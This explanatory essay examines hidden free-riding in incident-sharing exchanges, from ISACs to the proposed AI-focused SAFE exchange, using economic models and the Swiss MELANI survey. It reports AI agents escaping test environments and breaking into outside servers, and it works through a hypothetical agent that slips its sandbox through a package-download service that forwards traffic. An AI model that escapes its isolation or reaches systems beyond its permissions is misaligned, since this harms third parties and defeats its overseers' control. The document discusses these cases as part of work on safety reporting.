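# Hidden free-riding in safety information exchanges

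## Safety exchanges and the ways a member can hold back

In a safety exchange, organizations, often competitors, share reports of incidents, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and dangerous findings in confidence. The idea is that most failures happen to more than one organization, so if the first to suffer one describes it to the rest, they can fix the same weakness before it harms them. Members usually send their reports to a central body, whose analysts look for patterns, remove anything that would identify the sender and share the lessons with all members.

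Companies have long run such exchanges for computer security. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which dealt with attacks on essential US systems such as banking, electricity and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of those systems and saw most of the attacks on them, so the directive encouraged them to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, that would collect and analyse companies' reports and send the results to industry and the government. Its drafters expected the center to remove sensitive details, which they called "appropriately sanitizing" the information. They planned for a single center, but industry built one for each sector, starting with finance in 1999. Koepke (2017) counted 24 of them in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management.

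Much of what members of an ISAC share is indicators, technical signs of an attack such as a malicious internet address or a file's fingerprint. A bank can report a malicious address it sees in the morning, and other banks can block it by the afternoon. Members also exchange security practices and fixes, and meet on calls and at webinars, partly so that people at rival firms trust one another enough to talk.

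### Two exchanges for AI

AI developers have begun to build something similar. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In 2025 its member firms signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now tell one another through the Forum about attempts to copy their models by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part; Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. People familiar with the effort said that it remains limited because the companies are unsure how much antitrust rules allow them to share.

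Attempted copying is in one respect easy to report, because outsiders do the copying, every member loses by it, and a firm that reports an attempt admits to little more than having been a target. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would ask firms to tell rivals about their own failures, which is harder.

SAFE grew out of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within a week, the chip maker Nvidia and about two dozen other organizations had launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for AI security tools. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, when it published its draft of SAFE,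 according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) as a draft for comment. The proposal responds to the complaint that companies investigate their AI incidents internally and don't share the lessons. SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses in confidence, notify the organizations affected, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish tests, detection rules and configurations to guard against those failures. Its members would include model developers, businesses that use their models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded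 Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

The draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) would require a member to report any case in which its AI system entered a third party's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator had begun to suspect that the activity was unauthorized. The member would also have to report certain near misses, keep the evidence, including the prompts and the record of the agent's actions, and meet fixed reporting deadlines. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects the near-miss reports to be the most useful, because nobody publishes the story of an agent that probed a boundary and failed. Because near misses go unpublished,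 they are also the easiest incidents for a member to withhold.

SAFE does not appear to have started work. When the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September 2026, Virtualization & Cloud Review still described SAFE as a proposal, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, the front page of its website, still listed it as an open request for comments. In December, Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) covered the alliance's new tools for testing models but did not mention SAFE. No first report to the exchange appears to have been announced. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are among the firms that would have the most to report, were still outside the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive had noted in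 its earlier report on the draft that it was unclear how much traction the guidelines would get without OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What a report costs and what it earns

At a conference in Prague that October, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, addressed whether the alliance's members would really share information with their rivals. He granted that somebody would always ask whether sharing was best for their own company, and he pointed to the number of firms that had joined or were waiting to. That number doesn't show whether members will share, because a firm can belong to an exchange for years without sending it anything of value.

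To report an incident, a firm has to reconstruct it, write it up and get the text past its lawyers, and the people who can do this are usually still repairing the damage. Koepke's list of barriers to sharing, drawn from interviews and earlier research, includes staff shortages, damage to reputation, loss of customers, legal liability, the exposure of trade secrets and the risk that rivals will use the information to improve their own position. Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Threat Intelligence*, add a danger peculiar to security, that a report about an unrepaired weakness may leak to the people who would exploit it.

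The liability may discourage disclosure most in AI. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbor, a rule that would protect a company from the legal consequences of what it discloses. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told the outlet that the alliance took NASA's aviation safety reporting system as its model, but pilots who report to NASA do get some protection. The Federal Aviation Administration ordinarily waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The alliance is relying instead on security professionals' existing habit of sharing information. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice president, said in August, before anyone had a report to file, that there had been "very little pushback".

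A member of an exchange benefits mostly from other members' reports. It learns which attacks are circulating, repairs damage faster, and may need fewer analysts of its own. Reading the reports takes staff time, however. When Koepke asked 25 security officials which organizational problem was most likely to keep their firm out of an exchange or make it leave, 40% named a lack of people to process incoming data. But the benefits do not depend on what the member itself sends, because an exchange that distributes warnings to all its members includes those that report nothing.

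In a hypothetical exchange, each of 20 members has one finding a year. Reporting a finding costs the sender $10,000 in total and saves every other member $2,000. If everyone reports, each member receives 19 reports worth $38,000 altogether and pays $10,000, for a net gain of $28,000. A member that stops reporting while the others continue still receives the $38,000 but avoids the $10,000 cost. Every member has the same incentive to stop, but if they all do, nobody receives anything. More generally, suppose an exchange has n members, reporting costs the sender c, and each report is worth v to each recipient. A report then benefits the group whenever (n − 1)v is greater than c, but the sender loses c by reporting, whatever the others do.

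A member free-rides when it benefits from what others contribute while contributing less than it reasonably could. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modeled this for information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, each firm spends on security until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. When a second firm shares what it has learned, the first can get the same protection for less money, so it cuts its spending. Overall security may rise or fall as a result, and the paper derives the conditions for each. Sharing can leave every firm better off, but without some added incentive, each firm does better still by breaking the agreement and taking the other's information while giving none, so they all invest too little.

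Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result two years later in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). Their model assumes that firms sell rival products and set prices, and that security affects how much customers buy. Under those assumptions, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable when customers can switch easily between the products, although one might expect such strong competition to discourage sharing. Large firms gain more from sharing than small ones.

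The two papers differ on whether rivals will share, though they contradict each other less than they first seem to. In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model, the temptation to hold back comes from the security budget and would exist even if the two firms had no customers in common. Gal-Or and Ghose's model includes common customers, which give the firms a reason to share that the earlier model leaves out. Which effect is stronger in a given industry is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between banks, whose customers all suffer when trust in online banking falls, and AI developers, who compete to look safer than one another. Both models treat sharing as something a firm does more or less of, and neither covers a firm that appears to share but does not.

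Reporting also brings the sender some gains, r. Koepke mentions a better public image, standing among the other members, and access to experts and to government information. A member will report without prompting if r exceeds c. But much of r comes from a reputation for contributing, and a report with little in it may earn nearly the same reputation at a fraction of c. A firm that would lose too much by openly refusing may therefore do best by appearing to comply.

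### Four conditions

Hidden free-riding is free-riding by a member who appears to other members to be cooperating. To apply the idea to an actual case one needs something more exact. A member is free-riding in this hidden way on a particular finding when all of the following hold:

1. The member holds the finding.
2. It could share the finding at acceptable cost.
3. It does not share the finding in usable form and in time.
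4. The other members believe that it is cooperating.

Much depends on what counts as "acceptable" here, because every report imposes some burden and a member could call any burden too great. A workable test is whether the member would expect another member to bear the same burden for a finding of the same value. If it would be indignant that a rival withheld such a finding to save a week of a lawyer's time, then that much work is an acceptable burden for it too.

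The definition above mentions usable form and time because a simple count of reports would miss members who send reports that others can't use. Mohaisen and colleagues describe free-riding in the ordinary way, as joining a sharing community without giving it enough for others to benefit. They note that theoretical work had measured contribution by level of participation. By that measure, a member that sent indicators too old to act on would not count as a free-rider "in the typical sense", although it was contributing nothing meaningful.

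Free-riding is hidden only when the other members wrongly believe that the free-rider is cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic do not meet this condition, because they are outside the alliance that drafted SAFE and nobody in it supposes that they report to it. Both companies also published accounts of their own incidents in July. A member that tells the others it will not report near misses is not hiding either. The others can press it to report, expel it, or accept the arrangement. When they wrongly believe that a member is cooperating, they do none of these things, and its silence may also falsely reassure them that nobody has met a danger if nobody has reported it.

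In Koepke's survey, 80% of the firms that belonged to an exchange said they engaged at least once a week with the one they used most. Only about nine firms were members, so the percentage means little. More importantly, the question counted meetings, webinars and conference calls as engagement, so a firm could have truthfully answered "daily" without ever having sent a report.

There are four main ways to meet the conditions, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. An AI developer is testing an agent in an environment the developer believes is sealed. The agent discovers that a service for downloading software packages also forwards other traffic, and uses it to reach a third party's server. The developer stops the test and fixes the flaw, but other members of the exchange run the same service.

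A developer whose agent has escaped its isolation can hold back in four ways. It can lurk, which means receiving the exchange's reports while contributing none. From outside, this looks the same as having had no incident. It can make a trivial contribution, a report that tells the other members little that is new or useful, such as an accurate note that agents sometimes exceed their permissions and that operators should check their isolation. It can make a sanitized contribution, a report from which details have been removed, such as a description of the escape that omits the name of the service and the setting that was wrong. This is also free-riding, because the other members needed those two details and no legitimate interest required their removal. Finally, it can make a late contribution, one that arrives after most of its value to the other members has gone, such as a complete and candid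 account sent eight months later, when two other members have already had the same escape.

A member can combine these ways of holding back. Doing one of them once doesn't make a member a free-rider, because the term makes sense only for a pattern over many findings. Each can also resemble innocent behavior, so the definition has to be able to exclude innocent cases.

### Hard cases

A firm with three security staff might belong to an exchange for five years and never report anything. If nothing has happened to it that the other members do not already know about, it has no finding to share and is not free-riding. It benefits from the exchange as a household that never has a fire benefits from the fire brigade. If it did have an incident worth reporting but nobody with time to fill in a twelve-page form, the judgement depends on how much work reporting takes, which is partly up to the exchange.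 If the exchange starts to accept a ten-minute telephone call instead, the firm's silence becomes hard to excuse. Small firms do seem to be the ones short of staff: among the non-members in Koepke's survey who gave lack of people as their chief difficulty, 71% had fewer than 1,000 employees, though this percentage is again based on very few respondents.

A court order is a clearer excuse. If a judge forbids a company to discuss a breach during a lawsuit, no one would expect the company to share details and risk contempt of court. The excuse covers only what the order forbids, and only while the order is in force. The company meets all four conditions again if the order covers only customers' names and it also withholds the address from which the attack came, or if the order lapses in March and it is still silent in September. While the order is in force, the company can usually tell the other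 members that it holds something it is not free to share, so they know that information is being withheld, unless the order forbids even that.

A firm that has not noticed its own incident is not a free-rider under this definition, because it cannot report what it does not know. A slight drawback is that this seems to reward firms for not looking, since a developer that kept no record of what its agents did would have very few findings to withhold. But such carelessness is a different fault with different remedies, and the SAFE draft addresses it by requiring members to preserve evidence. If "holds a finding" included findings a firm would have made had it looked properly, every firm with a badly run security department would be a free-rider and the term would lose its use. Some cases lie in between. If the log recorded the escape and an analyst flagged it, but no manager ever opened the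 message, it seems right to say that the firm held the finding, since one of its employees knew.

The most troublesome case is the firm whose lawyers delete too much from habit. Its engineers write a full report. The legal department then uses a standard list to remove product names, dates, settings and anything that resembles an admission, as it does with every outgoing document. No one has decided to deprive the other members, and the engineers may be proud of how much they send. Still, the firm meets all four conditions: it has the finding, could share it without undue burden, does not share it in usable form, and has the others' trust.

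### Whether intent matters

One can respond to the lawyers' case by adding a fifth condition, that the member intends to hold back. This has some merit, because "free-rider" is an accusation in ordinary speech and sounds wrong for people who are doing their best. An exchange that accuses well-meaning members of free-riding may also lose them.

The reasons against it are stronger, at least for an exchange that wants to find out what it is missing. The other members lose as much from a careless deletion as from a deliberate one. Intent is also very hard to establish from outside, especially in an organization, where the engineer, the lawyer and the executive who produced the report may have had different aims. And a firm that does hold back on purpose will say it was habit. Economists have never required bad intentions to call something free-riding, and the firms in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's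 model are only trying to manage their own budgets.

The SAFE drafters took a similar position on a related matter. Axios quotes this sentence from the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer who believed that the test environment was simulated would still have to report. This rule gives only indirect support, because it concerns what people intended or believed when the incident happened, not what they intended when they wrote it up. But the same reasoning applies, since what the other members need to know does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

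Intent matters again when the exchange decides how to respond. Lawyers who delete settings from habit need a better template and perhaps a conversation, but a firm that deletes them on purpose will find a way round any template. The conversation also helps to tell the two apart. If a firm keeps removing the settings after the exchange has explained that its reports are unusable without them and shown that they are safe to share, it can no longer blame habit.

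In *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (2012), Catherine Connelly and colleagues studied individual employees and defined knowledge hiding as an intentional attempt to withhold or conceal something that another person has requested. They found three forms of it across three studies that used different methods. "Playing dumb" is pretending not to know. "Evasive hiding" is giving a wrong or irrelevant answer, or promising a full answer later with no intention of providing one. "Rationalized hiding" is giving a reason for not answering, such as that the material is confidential. The reason may be true, so this form need not involve deception.

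These kinds of hiding correspond fairly well to what a member of an exchange can do. Playing dumb is close to lurking when a firm has something to report. Evasive hiding resembles making a trivial contribution, or promising details that never come or come too late to matter. Rationalized hiding fits submitting an over-sanitized report with a note that legal constraints prevented fuller disclosure. The lawyers in the earlier example don't fit the scheme because they don't intend to hide anything.

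A more serious difference is that hiding involves a request, in which one colleague asks another a question and gets a poor answer. In an exchange, nobody knows what a member has found, so nobody can ask for it. Connelly and colleagues call withholding what no one has requested "knowledge hoarding" and expressly distinguish it from hiding. An agreed list of reportable events, like the one in the SAFE draft, would narrow the difference because it amounts to asking every member the same question in advance.

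Connelly and colleagues also found that distrust of the person asking predicted all three forms. It is uncertain whether this holds between companies as it does between colleagues, but Mohaisen and colleagues give a similar account of why members of security exchanges hold back. They attribute free-riding to the perceived risk of sharing, above all the fear that a report will leak. A member with this fear may not want to free-ride, and might send more reports if it trusted the exchange to keep them confidential.

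## Lurking: receiving reports and sending none

The word "lurker" comes from internet discussion groups, where it means someone who reads but never posts. ENISA's *Incentives and Challenges* (2010), a study by RAND Europe for the EU's network security agency, applied the word to exchanges between organizations. In the study, lurkers join to get useful information but share none, even when they have signed a code of conduct that commits them to sharing.

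Other members often can't tell that a lurker sends nothing, because reports can be anonymous. ISAC staff may remove the sender's name before they pass a report on. Most of the centers in ENISA's *Information Sharing and Analysis Centres (ISACs)*, a later study that drew on interviews in 17 EU countries, use web portals that allow anonymous sharing. A member that reads 40 anonymous reports in a year doesn't know whether 40 firms sent them or four. Lurking is easier to see in centers that use a mailing list, where every message shows who wrote it.

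### How many members contribute

Early American reviews of ISACs focused more on whether firms joined than on whether they contributed. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, listed the challenges that ISAC representatives saw. One was increasing the percentage of firms in each sector that belonged to the sector's ISAC.

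Another GAO review, covered by the security news site OODA Loop, found that the ISACs for telecommunications, electricity, information technology, energy and water shared little with the government. This is evidence that whole centers held back information, but it doesn't show what their members told one another. A bank or a power company might well speak openly with its competitors while telling officials nothing.

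The European studies are based on impressions rather than counts. For the 2010 report, RAND Europe asked security experts to rank 24 possible obstacles to sharing, first in an online survey and then at a workshop in Brussels. The experts said they did not think about free-riders when deciding whether to join or share. Lurking may have been rare in their exchanges, or they may not have noticed it. All of them were active in such exchanges, so the workshop would not have included anyone whom free-riders had driven out. According to the study, its few participants might not represent other exchanges.

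The later ENISA study defines a member as an organization that actively shares and receives information "and/or" pays the membership fee. A firm that pays every year and never sends a report meets that definition. The study also found that most ISACs had trouble evaluating their own work.

Contributors are easier to count on open platforms such as ThreatFox, a public database of indicators that normally shows who submitted each one, or in communities that use MISP, a free program for exchanging indicators. However, finding that a few contributors submitted most of the indicators would be weak evidence of lurking, since anyone may download public data and most who do never promised to contribute. Surveys by companies that sell sharing software are also weak evidence, because the seller has an interest in the results and may have surveyed its own customers. A firm that says it shares threat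 information may also only mean that it subscribes to some.

### The Swiss survey

The most direct evidence comes from Switzerland. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reports a late-2017 survey of the closed user group of MELANI-net, the national ISAC. The group had 424 members, of whom 262 answered the anonymous questionnaire. All members were senior managers in charge of cybersecurity at public bodies or at companies that run critical infrastructure. Swiss law did not require them to share anything.

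Mermoud and colleagues measured the frequency and intensity of sharing. For frequency, members rated five statements, such as "I frequently share my experience about information security with MELANI", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For intensity, members estimated how often they commented on other people's reports when they had the chance. Comments matter in this exchange because they lead to private meetings, often over lunch, where the managers trade the details.

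Members reported sharing rather little. Their average score for how often they shared was 2.68, below the neutral midpoint of 3. Average intensity fell between "rarely" (less than 10% of the chances) and "occasionally" (about 30%). Yet they rated the usefulness of sharing at 4.10 out of 5.

Few members seem to have shared nothing at all. Of the 237 whose answers went into the basic statistical model of frequency, 12 (5%) strongly disagreed with all five statements, and only one strongly agreed with all five. This suggests that pure lurking was much less common than sharing a little, but the 5% figure is uncertain. The remaining 187 members either ignored the survey or left relevant questions blank, and lurkers may be less likely than others to fill in a questionnaire about sharing. If none of those 187 lurked, lurkers made up 3% of the center; if all of them did, 47%. Both limits also assume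 that the 12 were lurkers and the other respondents were not, but someone who strongly denies sharing "frequently" may still share occasionally, and someone who only mildly denies it may never have shared.

The survey is more informative about what goes with sharing. Mermoud and colleagues tested six attitudes and expectations, while allowing for age, education, industry and length of membership. The links they found differed somewhat between sharing one's own information and commenting on other people's:

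| Members who scored higher on this | Shared their own information | Commented on others' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting help from others in return | More often | More often |
| Expecting better pay or job security | More often | No clear link |
| Trusting colleagues' knowledge | More often | No clear link |
| Believing that sharing reduces risk | No clear link | More often |
| Finding sharing laborious | Less often | Less often |
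| Expecting a better reputation | No clear link | No clear link |

An exchange can reduce the effort involved. Members who rated the effort one point higher scored about 0.23 points lower on frequency, a modest difference on a five-point scale. The link between effort and commenting was statistically stronger. At least some members may therefore stay silent because they are busy and the procedure is tedious.

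More surprisingly, members who expected to gain a reputation for contributing did not share more, although a firm that wants to look cooperative would seem to need one. The experts in the ENISA study likewise ranked a better reputation low among the reasons for taking part, but they ranked damage to reputation second among the obstacles. Mermoud and colleagues point out that their questions about reputation came from research on public online communities, where people compete for esteem, and may not suit a closed group that handles classified material. If the result holds, a firm with nothing to gain from looking generous has little reason to pretend to report, and may stay silent instead.

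These findings come from self-reports collected at a single point in time. Trusting their colleagues may lead members to share more, but it's equally possible that members who share a lot get to know their colleagues and come to trust them. Mermoud and colleagues therefore claim only an association and call for experiments.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

The survey asked members about their own behavior. An exchange trying to identify its lurkers can see only that they are silent, and a member may be silent for innocent reasons, such as having had no incident or having no one free to write one up. People interviewed for the 2010 ENISA study said that a small company may have less to contribute than a large one and would feel uncomfortable if others challenged it. The study also cites a survey of lurkers in online communities by Jenny Preece and colleagues. Some got what they wanted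 without posting, but others were afraid of mockery or of losing credibility, as a junior analyst among senior ones might be.

Some members who seem to be lurking do share information. *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, an earlier paper by Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues on the same Swiss survey, describes three "trust circles". Each time a member shares, it can choose to tell only the center's staff, selected peers in its industry, or everyone. A bank that reports every incident to the staff but none to the wider group looks like a lurker to the power companies, as does a manager who passes on everything in conversation but never writes anything down.

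Economists have studied the related problem of what a buyer or investor should conclude when someone who could disclose information says nothing. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions the audience should assume the worst. The audience must know that the other party has the information, and that party must be able to prove it at no cost and unable to lie about it.

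Suppose everyone knows that a company has had an incident, and that the damage was $1 million, $2 million, $3 million or $4 million, each equally likely. If companies in this position never disclosed, others would assume the average, $2.5 million. A company with $1 million or $2 million of damage would therefore disclose to look better. The companies still silent would then have average damage of $3.5 million, so a company with $3 million of damage would disclose too. Only a company with $4 million of damage would have no reason to disclose, so others could infer the amount from its silence.

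Lurking can work because the other members usually don't know whether a member has anything to report. If they did know, silence would be as damaging as a confession, and lurking would be pointless. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon's *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) analyze this uncertainty between company managers and their investors. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news, because managers with no news cannot prove that they know nothing.

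Suppose the same figures apply to an exchange, but half of all companies have had no incident and cannot prove it. If nobody disclosed, others would assume average damage of $1.25 million for a silent company. The company with $1 million of damage still gains by disclosing. Once it does, the average for the silent companies rises only to about $1.29 million, because so many of them have had no incident. A company with $2 million of damage would look worse if it disclosed, so it stays silent, as do the two with more damage, and only the mildest of the four incidents is disclosed.

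Companies disclose more when incidents are more common. If nine companies in ten have had an incident, those with $1 million and $2 million of damage both disclose. If only one in ten has, the assumed damage for a silent company is $250,000 and nobody discloses. Jung and Kwon derived the general result that managers disclose more when they are more likely to have information.

In a real exchange, unlike in these models, reporting costs money, so some members would stay silent even if everyone knew they had something to report. The cost makes silence more common and gives honest firms one more excuse for it, which lurkers can also use.

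### Four silent quarters

The models above concern how bad an incident was. An exchange may also want to know whether a silent member is honest, and a calculation shows how quickly it can tell from the member's silence.

Suppose an exchange has 100 members, of which 80 are honest and report whenever they have something to report, and 20 are lurkers and never report. Suppose also that an honest member has something to report in 60% of quarters. The chance that it has nothing to report for four quarters in a row is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so about two honest members will be silent all year, along with all 20 lurkers. Only about two of the 22 silent members are honest, so a given silent member has about a 9% chance of being honest, compared with 80% for a member picked at random.

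Now suppose that an honest member has something to report in only 5% of quarters. The chance of having nothing to report for four quarters is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. About 65 of the 80 honest members are then silent all year, along with the 20 lurkers. The chance that a silent member is honest is therefore about 77%, only slightly below the 80% for all members.

In general, if a share h of the members is honest and an honest member has something to report in a share p of quarters, the chance that a member is honest after k silent quarters is h(1 − p)^k ÷ [h(1 − p)^k + (1 − h)]. With h at 80%, it falls as follows:

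| Quarters in which an honest member has something to report | After 1 silent quarter | After 4 | After 8 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 9% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 76% | 62% | 40% | 4% |
| 5% | 79% | 77% | 73% | 59% |

At the 5% rate, a member has to be silent for about seven years before they are as likely to be a lurker as not. It would take about 18 years of silence to justify as much suspicion as four silent quarters do at the 60% rate. Expelling everyone who had been silent for a year would remove 20 lurkers at either rate, along with two honest members at the 60% rate and 65 at the 5% rate.

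Lurking is therefore hardest to detect when the events are rare and grave. Other members also most need to hear about these events, and in the adapted disclosure example the serious incidents were the ones that stayed hidden. Besides the information they contain, near-miss reports can help reveal lurkers. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so an exchange that requires members to report them, as the SAFE draft does for some, has more occasions to expect a report from an honest member.

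The calculation assumes that the exchange knows how often an honest member would have something to report. Usually it doesn't, and the rate differs between members. Suppose half the honest members are large firms with something to report in 60% of quarters, the other half are small firms with something to report in 5%, and the exchange treats them all alike. After four silent quarters, the chance that a member is honest is about 63%, almost entirely because small honest firms are so often silent. A large lurker can therefore pass as honest unless the exchange takes size into account. Estimating each member's rate is a separate problem, which comes up again with incidents that nobody reports.

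### Whether to tolerate lurkers

Reading a report does not use it up. Once someone has produced information, others can use it at little additional cost, according to the 2010 ENISA study. If a 21st firm joins the 20 in the earlier example but sends no reports, it gains $40,000 a year from the others' reports, and they pay no more than before. An exchange meant to prevent harm should count that as a success.

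A member that only receives reports may still protect others by protecting itself. Mermoud and colleagues note that the Swiss members run infrastructure that is ultimately all connected, and large companies told ENISA that they share with less advanced ones partly because a threat seldom stops at one firm. If a small supplier reads a warning and fixes the vulnerability, attackers can no longer use that vulnerability to get into its customers' networks.

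Some exchanges have deliberately made room for firms that receive reports but send none. According to the 2010 ENISA study's account of a 2004 GAO survey of 15 ISACs, centers found it hard to include small organizations that needed help but lacked the resources to contribute or pay. The financial sector's ISAC responded by offering several levels of service, from free basic service to paid extras, so that cost would not exclude anyone.

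The Swiss survey offers little evidence that listeners learn and later begin to contribute. Each additional year of membership was associated with a rise of only about 0.02 points in sharing frequency, which would amount to 0.2 points over ten years. In the full model, this association fell just short of statistical significance.

Lurking can, however, discourage the members who do contribute. The working paper by Mermoud and colleagues sets out the usual argument that people who expect others to take without giving will refuse to give, until everyone is waiting for everyone else. Their survey partly supports this, since members who expected help in return shared more. But the survey measured expectations, not the number of lurkers, and the experts in Brussels were not very worried about free-riders. Contributors can hardly resent lurking they don't know about. The damage to morale probably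 comes later, when a member finds out that a firm it had trusted for years has never sent anything, and begins to wonder whether other members are lurking too.

Leaks are a more immediate problem. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of a leak would be about 18% with 20 recipients and 63% with 100. A lurker may also have less reason to be careful, since it has no reports in the exchange that someone else could leak in return. The experts in the 2010 study ranked both fear of leaks and group size above free-riding as obstacles to sharing, the latter because people in a large group are less likely to trust one another.

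Exchanges already exclude some parties because of what they might do with the information, regardless of how much they would contribute. ENISA found that large cybersecurity companies tend not to take part in the European centers, mainly because members suspect they would use the information for their own business. Regulators seldom belong either, since firms are reluctant to describe their weaknesses to a body that can punish them.

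The case for tolerating lurkers is a good one for firms that have nothing to report or would find reporting very burdensome, but it does not apply to a firm that withholds a finding the others need. Withholding that finding may do the others serious harm, even though they lose little by letting the firm receive their reports.

An open listen-only membership would help to distinguish firms with little to report from firms that withhold reports. Firms that expect to have little to report could join as listen-only members, and nobody would mistake them for contributors. Silence among the remaining members would then be easier to interpret. In the mixed example above, moving the small firms into a listen-only group would leave the large firms, which have something to report in 60% of quarters, so four silent quarters would be strong evidence of lurking. Some large lurkers would no doubt ask to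 move as well, but the other members would then know not to expect reports from them and could decide what they should receive.

### Attendance and contribution rules

Small exchanges have an older method, which is to require members to attend meetings. One person interviewed for the 2010 ENISA study belonged to an unnamed exchange that expelled members for failing to attend. An existing member had to propose each new one, every participant had to bring an official commitment from senior management, and the group limited its size. The study also describes other exchanges that relied on regular meetings, including a Dutch cybercrime exchange that met face to face every two months.

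An attendance rule makes lurking harder but does not prevent it, because a person can sit through every meeting and say nothing. A firm can avoid filling in a form without telling a lie, but its representative at a meeting may have to tell 15 colleagues whether anything has happened since last time. Regular meetings also give the host a chance to act. Two hosts told the ENISA researchers that they could remind members who were not sharing of the consequences of staying silent.

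This works best where all the members know each other. The experts at the Brussels workshop agreed that a group can grow too big for it, though they did not say at what size. An exchange with hundreds of members could still hold such meetings separately for each industry, but members in one group would then have to rely on the host to tell them who was contributing in the other groups.

Removing a member for not contributing is harder than removing one for not attending. The later ENISA study recommends that members have the right to expel a party, under a fair and documented procedure, if they have proof that it does not share as required. Silence alone will rarely prove this, as the 5% case shows. Proof is more likely to come from outside, for instance when a newspaper or a court reveals an incident the member had known about for months.

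Fees are a gentler tool. Some of the experts ENISA interviewed believed that a mandatory fee motivates members to share more, and the study gives the European energy ISAC as an example. That is plausible if firms that have paid want an active exchange in return. But a firm might equally feel that it has done its part by paying, and the study doesn't settle the question because it doesn't compare centers with and without fees.

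Rewarding firms for membership alone could easily make lurking worse. The 2010 study discusses whether insurers might lower premiums for firms that belong to an exchange, or whether regulators might put membership on their audit checklists. Either would give firms a reason to join but no reason to report. Insurers seem to have avoided this mistake, since the experts at the workshop said that taking part was not enough by itself to earn a lower premium. The study also cites the legal scholar Amitai Aviram, who warned that any subsidy should go only to organizations that participate effectively.

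The most obvious remedy is to require a minimum number of reports. Many file-sharing networks did something similar when too many users downloaded without uploading. The working paper by Mermoud and colleagues describes how these networks removed free-riders or turned them into "forced riders" by making contributions mandatory. A music file uploaded under compulsion is as good as any other, but members decide what goes into a report, and Mermoud and colleagues warn that people who have to share may send information that is irrelevant, late or false. A lurker with a quota of four reports a year can meet it with reports from which the others learn almost nothing.

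## Trivial contributions: many reports of little use

Suppose an exchange requires four reports a year, and a bank has suffered one serious intrusion that it would rather not describe. In January the bank passes on a list of malicious addresses from a commercial supplier that half the other members also use. In April it submits a day's firewall log, 30,000 lines recording every outside computer that tried to connect, without comment. In July it summarizes a software flaw that the manufacturer announced the week before. In October it reports that an employee received a fraudulent email, recognized it and deleted it. The bank has met its quota with four true reports, and the other members know nothing about the intrusion.

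An honest member with nothing worse to report might send any of these four reports. A second sighting of a malicious address can confirm that an attack is still going on, and a member with good search tools may find something in the raw firewall data. A small firm may have missed the manufacturer's announcement. The bank is free-riding only because it is also withholding the intrusion.

### What the readers pay

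A member that sends trivial reports withholds as much useful information as a lurker does, and it also takes up the other members' time. In the earlier example of 20 members, suppose that reading a report and deciding whether it matters takes $50 of an analyst's time. A trivial report that the sender wrote in five minutes then costs the other 19 members a total of $950.

If only one report in 40 is useful, a reader spends $2,000 on sorting to gain $2,000. Below that share, the reader does better to ignore the exchange, but then it also misses the useful reports from honest members. In general, if sorting a report costs s and a useful one is worth v, the reports are worth reading only while the useful share is above s ÷ v. Sending enough trivial reports can therefore do more harm than sending none. Some firms may be close to this limit, since a lack of people to process incoming data was already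 the most common organizational problem in Koepke's survey.

### A feed built for speed and volume

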